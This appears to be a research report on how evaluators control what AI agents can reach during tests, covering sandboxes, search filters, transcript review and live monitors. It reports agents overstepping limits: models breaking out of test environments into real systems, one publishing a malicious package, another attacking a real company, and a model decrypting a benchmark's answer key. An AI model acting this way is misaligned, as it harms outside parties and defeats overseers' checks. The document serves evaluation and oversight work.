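*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against trusting a model's published cutoff date. Developers publish it to tell users when the model's answers may be out of date, not to guarantee to testers that it has no later information. A model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and some developers publish no cutoff. The release date is a safer limit because developers seldom change a model's weights after release. But they may still add recent facts to the instructions that the model receives with every request.

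An evaluator with access to the training data can also run an overlap check, which searches for long runs of words that appear in both the data and the test. Without that access, the evaluator can look for indirect signs, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to a question's exact wording. These checks are good at finding copies but may miss translations and thorough paraphrases. They also miss cases where a model learned the relevant facts from ordinary pages without seeing the question.

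### Asking a model to forget

An evaluator who tests forecasting with questions about future events may have to wait months or years for the answers. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the model may already know what happened. Some researchers have therefore told models to answer as if it were an earlier date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore later knowledge when told to. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 were resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that did so should have done about equally well on both groups.

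They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% gets 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups overall. The share ranged from 33% on politics and geopolitics questions to 91% on business questions. Elections and wars get heavy coverage, which may make their outcomes harder for a model to ignore.

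Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. The three reasoning models mentioned nothing from after the chosen date in 98.8% of their explanations, slightly more often than the other models. Yet with these explanations, their average gap in Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others. A model can avoid mentioning that a candidate withdrew from an election and still give that candidate a suspiciously low chance of winning.

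The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about. This is good evidence that leaked knowledge explains much of the gap, although it comes from only two models.

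All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow the instruction better, but the reasoning models' worse results give little reason to expect that. *Time Machine Experiments* also describes the method as unreliable, especially when later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. For instance, a model told that it is 2019 may avoid mentioning the pandemic but still predict a bad year for airlines.

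### Searching or remembering?

Earlier learning also makes tests of web search hard to interpret. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates whether search agents find answers on the web or only use it to confirm what they remember. In this study, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without search tools when given four attempts at each. Its score for a single attempt would be lower.

With search, counted in the same way, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar scores, 73.0% and 69.8%. Searching added 49.4 points to DeepSeek's score, which was only 20.4% without tools, and 28.5 points to MiniMax's.

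The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. The researchers take this as a sign that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. Another possible explanation is that some of the remaining documents, which looked relevant but didn't contain the answer, misled the models. A careful agent might also drop a remembered answer that it can't confirm.

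The search records are more direct evidence. For every model the researchers examined, more than half of the queries were based on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had found. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on a fact from the previous 90 days. The researchers avoided major news because developers may add it to a model soon after it breaks. Without search, every model scored below 2%. These are some of the scores with search, averaged over four attempts.

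| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

The 11 models lost between 13.8 and 35.8 points. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but lost the least, and it beat GLM 5.1 on the new questions. The new questions don't seem harder in themselves, because people using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

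The agents could answer almost none of the new LiveBrowseComp questions from memory but answered between 28% and 43% with search, so they were doing some real searching. Memory seems to explain much of the gap between these scores and their higher scores on BrowseComp. As the facts in LiveBrowseComp enter training data, models will be able to answer more of its questions from memory too, so a model trained a year later will need new questions.

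## How can access to information be controlled while the test runs?

New questions like those in LiveBrowseComp address only what a model remembers from training. The evaluator also has to control what the system can access during the test. The table lists six ways to do this, from most to least restrictive.

| Control | What the system can reach | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
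| Fully offline | The task's own files | Answers left in those files | Tasks that need outside sources become impossible |
| Offline with preinstalled tools | The files, plus software and manuals chosen beforehand | Answers inside that software | Someone has to predict what each task will need |
| Frozen corpus | A stored collection of documents | Unintended answers in the collection | Building and checking the collection |
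| Allowlist | A few named sites | Anything those sites hold or pass on | Working out which sites a fair attempt needs |
| Blocklist | Everything except named sites | Copies of the answers on other sites | Finding the copies and keeping the list up to date |
| Open access with recording | Everything | Everything | Reading the records, and the risk to outsiders |

### Working without a connection

In a fully offline test, the sandbox has no internet access. The system can't search the web, download anything or contact a helper, so nobody has to review its web traffic afterwards. The evaluator can repeat the test years later under the same conditions. The only answers that can leak are those already inside the sandbox, such as a bug fix recorded in a program's change history.

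As with robots, an agent whose model runs on its developer's server needs one connection to that server. The evaluator then has to switch off any search tool on the developer's side. Otherwise the model could search the web while the evaluator, monitoring the sandbox, saw only the usual traffic between the agent and its model.

Agents that work on software often need packages, which are ready-made code that other programs rely on. CAISI reviewed its logs and found that agents used the internet most often to install packages. An evaluator can install them beforehand and keep the test offline, but has to work out which ones each task requires. If a package is missing, the agent may fail at something it could otherwise have done easily. Running the official solution inside the sealed sandbox can reveal missing packages, although a different, equally good solution may need others.

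Preinstalled software can also contain the answer, so for tasks based on old bugs the evaluator has to install versions from before the fix.

### BrowseComp-Plus and the frozen corpus

A test of web search can use a frozen corpus, which is a stored collection of documents with a search tool that covers nothing else. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp, the benchmark whose answer key Claude Opus 4.6 later decrypted.

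BrowseComp had 1,266 questions with answers, but no list of the pages that supported them. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find the evidence online. Fourteen students then checked whether the pages justified every clue in the question. If the pages didn't, the students searched for at least another 20 minutes before giving up. The checking took more than 400 hours. The researchers dropped questions when o3 produced no usable evidence, when they couldn't save one of the pages, or when the students couldn't complete the evidence, which left 830 questions.

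A collection containing only the right pages would have made the search too easy, so the researchers added distractors. They had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones, then searched Google for these and saved the results. The corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents that support its answer and 76 distractors.

Because every system searches the same documents, researchers can change one part of a system and measure the effect. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older search method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer method that uses a language model to compare meanings. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%. When given all the supporting documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, so the corpus evidently contains what a model needs for nearly every question.

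The corpus is tiny compared with the web, so Chen and colleagues tested whether its size mattered by enlarging it to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the newer search method and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The newer method still did better, but its lead shrank from about seven points to less than two. A second weak model showed the same pattern less strongly. The small corpus may exaggerate how much a better search method helps, though the researchers didn't repeat the check with a strong model.

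The selection of questions may also have made the test easier, since a question was kept only if o3 or the students could find its evidence and save it. Researchers also can't use a stored collection to test how an agent handles broken links, changing pages or today's news. But they can use it to run experiments that are impossible on the live web, such as the one in LiveBrowseComp that removed every document supporting the right answer.

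Researchers were still using BrowseComp-Plus in August 2026. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports a BrowseComp-Plus score of 7.7% for its own method and 6.8% for a standard one. The difference is seven or eight questions, which could be chance even with a fixed corpus. With a live search engine that changed between the two runs, the scores would be almost no evidence of which method is better.

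### CAISI's allowlist and its rules

An allowlist names the only sites a system may contact, and the sandbox blocks every other connection. In late 2025 CAISI adopted this approach for its cybersecurity tests, in which agents may install packages and use certain approved domains. It ran its coding tests fully offline.

The difference reflects what the agents had used the internet for. In the cybersecurity tests, they had also consulted manuals and "cheat sheets" for programming languages. In code-breaking challenges, some had used FactorDB, a public database of numbers already split into prime factors. FactorDB can supply the hardest step, but CAISI counts its use as legitimate, presumably because human contestants use it too.

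An allowlist can still expose answers if a site on it contains them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that agents used a package manager, the tool that downloads and installs packages, to get newer versions of the code. An allowlist for programming would normally include the site that the package manager downloads from. An evaluator can prevent agents from getting the newer code by running a private copy of that site containing only versions older than the repair.

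A network block also can't distinguish between fair and unfair uses of the same site, so CAISI rewrote its instructions to the models. The original Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs, while those for CVE-Bench, the server-attack test, were too strict. Models were "only allowed to use the information, files, and machine instances provided to you" and would "fail the interview" if they looked up published attacks. Read literally, this stopped them from downloading the source code of the program they were attacking, which a human researcher would often do.

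The new rule begins, "You may download and inspect the source code for the target software." The only thing it forbids is looking up more information about the flaw, such as analyses or attack code. Another new rule requires the agent to use the flaw described, so an agent that merely crashes the server fails the task.

The clearer wording also reduced false alarms when other models reviewed the transcripts. But an instruction alone doesn't prevent violations, so CAISI recommends enforcing the rules by discarding the affected attempts if violations are rare, or building the check into the scoring if they are common.

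### The Winograd contest's wired line

The organisers of the 2016 Winograd contest planned a similar arrangement for programs that needed the internet. Morgenstern and colleagues, writing before the event, said the room would have no wireless or mobile-phone access. Programs would use a wired connection to reach a highly restricted set of sites and Google's search engine, and the organisers would monitor and record all traffic. Each team would bring its program on a laptop with a disk of at most one terabyte, though teams could negotiate the size.

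If a program qualified for a prize and had used the internet, its team had to hand over the laptop. At an undisclosed time in the following two weeks, the organisers would run the program on the test again and compare the results. They expected small differences, because a web search doesn't always return the same pages.

The organisers wanted to run a winning program again to verify that it could achieve similar results twice. The repeat run would also have made secret human help much harder. Someone feeding in answers through a permitted site could be ready on the day of the contest, but would have to stay on call for two weeks for the repeat. The check was weaker against stored answers, because the program would face the same questions. It could have saved its first answers on the laptop, or a helper who had seen the questions could have posted the answers where Google would find them.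 New questions would have prevented this, but the organisers found good ones difficult to write.

Google was another weak point. Its results include extracts from sites across the web, so a program could read text from a page it wasn't allowed to open. The later check of MMLU questions found answers in extracts like these.

The organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge published two versions of the rules for the July 2016 contest. The more detailed version kept the wired line, the blocked wireless signals, the restricted sites and the recording. Teams had to submit their programs by 1 July and give notice if they needed a search engine, and a program could use five minutes of computing time per question. The other version offered only "limited access" under certain circumstances, and contestants had to ask for details.

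Neither version included the surprise repeat run, but under the second, the committee could demand a demonstration if a winning team's explanation of its program was implausible. No entry reached the 65% needed for even the smallest prize, so the organisers had no winner to check.

### PaperBench and its blocklist

A blocklist leaves the web open except for certain sites. The evaluator can block these sites, as Han and colleagues did with Hugging Face, or forbid them and penalise any system that uses them.

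In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and write all the code themselves. They could browse the web because the task involves downloading software and data, but they were penalized for using sites on a list drawn up for each paper. The list included the authors' own code and any other reproductions online.

Nothing blocked agents from opening forbidden sites. After the runs, a program searched the logs for forbidden addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Agents had used a forbidden source in 10 of 646 runs, and the researchers scored those runs zero. The best agent in the main experiment averaged 21.0% over three attempts at each paper, so each zero would lower such an agent's average by about a third of a percentage point.

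Searching a log for a few addresses costs almost nothing compared with the rest of the test. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper cost $400 in model use and $66 in automated grading, or about $9,300 for all 20 papers. Most of the work in the check is compiling the list of addresses for each paper and updating it when new copies appear. A technical block would need the same list, but it would save the attempt, whereas a penalty discards a run that may have cost hundreds of dollars.

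Either method misses copies that aren't on the list. The PaperBench agents also had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, in case an experiment required them. An agent could have used the credit to ask another model for advice, and a search for forbidden addresses wouldn't have revealed this.

### Open access with recording

An evaluator can also leave the whole web open, record what the system does, and separate fair from unfair use afterwards. This suits tasks where nobody can predict which sources the system will need. CAISI accepts that some tasks need full access, and that for others full access may be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum capability.

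However, recording a model's actions doesn't prevent them, and a person or another model has to read the records, which can cover thousands of actions in a long task. Internet access also creates a risk to outsiders. The agents that took unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking exercise had unrestricted internet access and disabled safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since decided to assess outside testers' requests to give its models internet access.

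### Searching the web as it was

Forecasting tests based on past events need to restrict searches by date as well as by site, because a search could find the outcome even if the model never learned it in training. The system may search for evidence only in pages from before a chosen date. The easiest way to do this is with an ordinary search engine's date filter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested two of these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each from Google, with the date filter set to return only pages from before the question opened. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

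| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures are approximate, since the model's ratings exactly matched people's on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages. Pages that revealed the answer, the worst leaks, were also rare. Questions from 2025 that had at least one such page had 2.6 on average. An agent that opened five pages at random would usually miss them, but a good search agent is more likely to find them because it doesn't choose at random.

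The researchers next gave gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, different sets of pages for 93 of those questions. With no pages, its Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With only clean pages, it was 0.242. With only pages that revealed or strongly indicated the answer, the score improved to 0.108. An ordinary search would mix these pages with clean ones, so the benefit might be smaller. Still, an evaluator who trusted the filter could easily mistake the effect of leaked answers for forecasting ability.

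Later information gets past the filters in several ways. Website owners update old pages. For example, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. New headlines also appear beside old articles, such as one about a missile launch in December 2023 next to an article from 2016. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

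An omission can also reveal the answer. One question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

Leaks were more common for older dates, probably because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025.

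Even if every page is old, the search engine uses present-day knowledge to choose which ones to show. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. A forecaster could infer from this that the institute was about to become important. The paper suggests using a search method that only counts words, or one based on a model trained before the chosen date, though either may give worse results.

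### Screening pages or storing them

An evaluator can let the agent use the live web and have a language model screen every result before the agent sees it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. It received the question, the date and the correct answer, and removed any result that was too recent or gave the answer away.

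With the filter on, five models' scores on 61 past questions fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4's score fell from 64.4 to 33.1. One question asked for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts. With the filter, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40, which look like real forecasts. A simple date filter wouldn't have been enough, because a page of historical share prices keeps the same address and an old date while its owner adds new prices every day.

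Chai and colleagues checked a sample of the filter's decisions by hand. The filter missed 2 of 67 leaks and wrongly removed 18 of 233 harmless items, so part of the fall in scores may come from the loss of legitimate evidence. The researchers preferred to remove too much because an agent that sees the answer no longer has to forecast it, while one that loses an article can usually find similar evidence elsewhere.

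Giving the filter the correct answer causes a different problem, because the filter can then remove accurate predictions made before the outcome was known. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The filter removed the article because the prediction matched the outcome. If it removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones, the remaining evidence will mislead the agent.

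*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoided this by using a reviewer model that sees neither the question nor the answer. The model judges only whether the text was public before the chosen date and withholds a page if the timing is unclear. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages at both low and high effort, the high-effort review found later information in only 14 pages that the low-effort review had passed.

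The alternative to screening is a frozen archive in which every document has a reliable date. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) chose this for *FutureSim* after finding problems with date filters in commercial search services. Their archive has 7.36 million news articles. The agents work through about three simulated months, starting in late December 2025, and each day's articles become available only when the simulation reaches that day.

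Goel and colleagues also disabled the agents' web search tools and commands such as curl, which fetches web pages, and blocked access to the folders that held later articles. The study's own search tool partly relies on a language model that Chen and colleagues used in August 2025, so events in 2026 can't influence which old articles it favours.

Wang and colleagues compared screening with an archive. For forecasts as of 1 July 2026, they stored about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they last stood before that date. Eight models answered 287 questions under four conditions. The scores below use the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score B into 100 × (1 − √B). Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

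| Model | No sources | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |

All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by 0.9 points on average on the questions they all answered. The archive can't contain anything published after 1 July, so this small gap suggests that leaks through the screening probably added little. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, leaky pages raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the same index from about 51 to 67, although the questions were different.

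Some of the screened web's small lead probably came from legitimate sources that the archive lacked. In health, the screened web raised scores by 6.2 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the archive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some questions, such as those about drug approvals, depend on company and regulator pages that a news archive may not contain. In finance and economics, which the news covers thoroughly, the archive did about as well as the screened web. The archive also returns the same results every time, which a live search may not.

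### When the model knows the real date

These precautions are less effective if the model can get the real date from another source. In 2025 Andon Labs, which tests agents in a simulated business, complained in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that OpenAI's service gave GPT-5 the current date. One simulation was set in August 2026, but GPT-5 mini had access to the real date, in September 2025. After detecting the conflict, it began to treat other parts of the simulation as suspect, such as how readily suppliers accepted payment. OpenAI replied that an option to override the date would not be available soon.

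In a test on past events, knowing the real date can reveal an outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because that answer could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. To prevent this, an evaluator should use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

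The actual date still reaches models through newer software. Wang and colleagues told every model to answer as of 1 July 2026, but they ran two GPT-6 models through Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that adds the date of the run. Knowing the date doesn't seem to have helped these models much, since GPT-6 Astra without sources scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5.5, which ran through different software. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can control everything the model receives and leave the date out. For other models, the evaluator may have to inspect what the developer's software adds before trusting a simulated date.

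## How do evaluators find out whether the isolation held?

One quick check is to try opening an outside website from inside the sandbox before the test begins. If the page loads, the sandbox isn't sealed. But this tests only the routes the evaluator thinks of, and it can't show whether an agent with some permitted access kept to the rules. For that, the evaluator needs a record of what the agent did.

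The usual record is a transcript of the agent's commands, their results and often the reasoning the model wrote. Transcript review means reading these records to find rule-breaking.

### How CAISI reviews transcripts

People rarely have time to read every transcript of a long task, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. CAISI therefore uses language models to review the transcripts, and people check what the models flag.

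CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers. For example, it could tell a reviewer model to flag every internet search, or every success that differed from the expected solution. This produced false alarms, but people could read them and narrow the criteria, whereas they would not have known to look for a type of cheating that the reviewers missed altogether.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain a breach. An oversensitive reviewer catches 90% of breaches but also flags 10% of the harmless transcripts, so people have to read about 104 transcripts to find four or five breaches. A more selective reviewer flags only 1% of the harmless transcripts, so people have to read only about 12 transcripts, but it misses half the breaches.

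CAISI gives each transcript to several reviewer models and combines their scores, so one model's occasional mistake matters less. Disagreements between the models also helped CAISI find unclear rules and rewrite them. If two reviewers each missed 20% of breaches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of breaches would get past both. But similar models probably make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher.

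Reviewers also need to know what a fair solution looks like. In hacking challenges, designers hide the target string in many ways, so an odd-looking route may be the intended one. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when it gave them the official solutions. It also told them whether each attempt had succeeded, which they had struggled to work out, and gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Because shared solutions can leak, CAISI suggests that benchmark designers could release them only on request.

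The reviewer models give the message number of each suspected problem, so a person can go straight to it. CAISI stores the person's verdict and uses it to test later versions of the system. This testing measures how well a new reviewer catches known kinds of cheating, but not how many cases no reviewer has caught. An evaluator could estimate that by planting breaches in some transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find.

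### Live monitoring and repeat runs

Transcript review happens after the test, so it can correct a score but can't stop a breach. A live monitor checks the agent's actions during the test and can end the run. It can also watch network traffic, where a connection to an outside address shows up however the agent explains it.

AISI discovered the July 2026 incident in its hacking exercise through unusual traffic, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July. The staff running the exercise began reading the transcripts within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor designed to follow the evaluation itself.

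Repeat runs help when an evaluator suspects a leak but can't find it in the records. Suppose an agent passes a task in nine out of ten attempts in the original sandbox but only two out of ten in a sealed one that another team built. Something in the original sandbox was probably helping it, unless the new one lacks a tool the task requires. One pass in the original and one failure in the sealed sandbox would be much weaker evidence.

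### What a clean record proves

An evaluator who finds no breach in *n* runs still can't conclude that breaches never happen. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The limit is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

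This assumes that the check catches every breach. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the chance of a detected breach in each run is *pd*, and the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). With 1,000 runs and a check that catches half of all breaches, the limit is about 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%.

| Clean runs | Check catches every breach | Catches half | Catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
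| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

A clean record of 1,000 runs from a check that catches a tenth of breaches is no stronger evidence than 100 clean runs from a perfect check. An evaluator who doesn't know *d*, the share of breaches the check catches, can't calculate the limit. *d* can also change, since reviewers often depend on the reasoning a model writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening.

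Assuming that runs are independent is often a mistake too. If 1,000 runs share one badly configured server, the outside connection is open in all of them or in none. A thousand clean transcripts may mean only that no agent tried to use it. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on how often agents cross a boundary under the test conditions, but only a check of the network can show whether the boundary exists.

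The limit also applies only to the models and tasks in the sample. In September 2026 AISI reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, more often than earlier OpenAI models, made unsanctioned attacks on software that other programs depend on. One model's clean record may therefore be weak evidence about how its successor will behave.

### Anthropic's unnoticed connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed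 to reach had not noticed the access.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. It would probably have found no breaches and calculated an upper limit of 0.3% on the breach rate. That limit would have been correct, but it would have allowed for more than 400 breaches across all the runs.

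All the incidents happened in hacking challenges from one outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, and neither company knew. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the access routes beforehand would have helped expose the fault sooner.

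The first review also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set that the original search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Here *d* was below 1 because the transcripts never reached the reviewers, so planting breaches in the transcripts under review would not have revealed the problem.

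Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure *d* precisely. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these cases before it widened the search. The result is good evidence that incidents this serious were rare, but the search may have missed a few more.

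### What a false statement does to a test

A model that has been told it has no internet access has reason to treat every website it reaches as part of the simulation. It is especially likely to do so in a hacking exercise, because designers often include realistic companies and networks.

In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a real public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks correctly gave the year as 2026.

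In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions). By September, it had changed its assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

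The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Something earlier in the transcript had evidently distorted the model's judgement. The false statement, the model's earlier reasoning and its pursuit of the task may each have contributed, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

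Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It continued the attack in all four of its runs. The instructions hadn't defined which systems it could attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. For this model, the lack of a rule about permitted targets seems to have mattered at least as much as the false statement.

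An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging in July. But when the researchers repeated the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The false statement also makes the result unreliable. Anthropic wanted to measure whether a model could solve a self-contained challenge. With an open connection, the model could succeed by using outside information or fail because it had spent its time on the wrong target. The affected runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

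The runs also don't cleanly test whether a model would knowingly attack a real company. The evaluator would have to know what the model believed, and Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about this based on what the model said. One false statement may also make a model doubt the true ones, as happened with GPT-5 mini in Andon Labs' simulation.

A model's mistaken reasoning can even mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

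### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks. It left its connection open on purpose because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do, and the agents needed to download tools. A network check would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, or about 21% of its 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%.

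The other five models took no such actions in 44 combined runs. This doesn't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 95% upper limit on their rate of such actions is still about 7%. Even that limit treats the five models as one. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left online.

AISI identifies several faults in the design. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the connection, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. That mistake only partly explains the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI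 had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.

Anthropic's evaluators wrongly believed the network was isolated, while AISI's knew it was open but misjudged what the agents would do with it. In both cases, the instructions did not specify which outside systems were off limits, and some agents had trouble completing the task as intended. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after being unable to abort the task. A way to stop and report a problem might have prevented this.

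### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the day it first found signs of unexpected internet access. It restarted them after adding the safeguards described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). A live monitor now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

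Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt a set of practices that Anthropic itself follows. By default, these tests have no internet access except a connection to the model, and the evaluator confirms this before each one. The evaluator also checks that the task can be solved and runs a live monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise.

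Anthropic now also recommends describing those limits with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false, so a model that finds an open connection still has an instruction not to use it, whether or not it treats the environment as real.

Before a series of runs, evaluators should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, then stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. In a related exercise in April, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A sandbox that prevents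 escape may therefore still contain clues that the agent is being tested.

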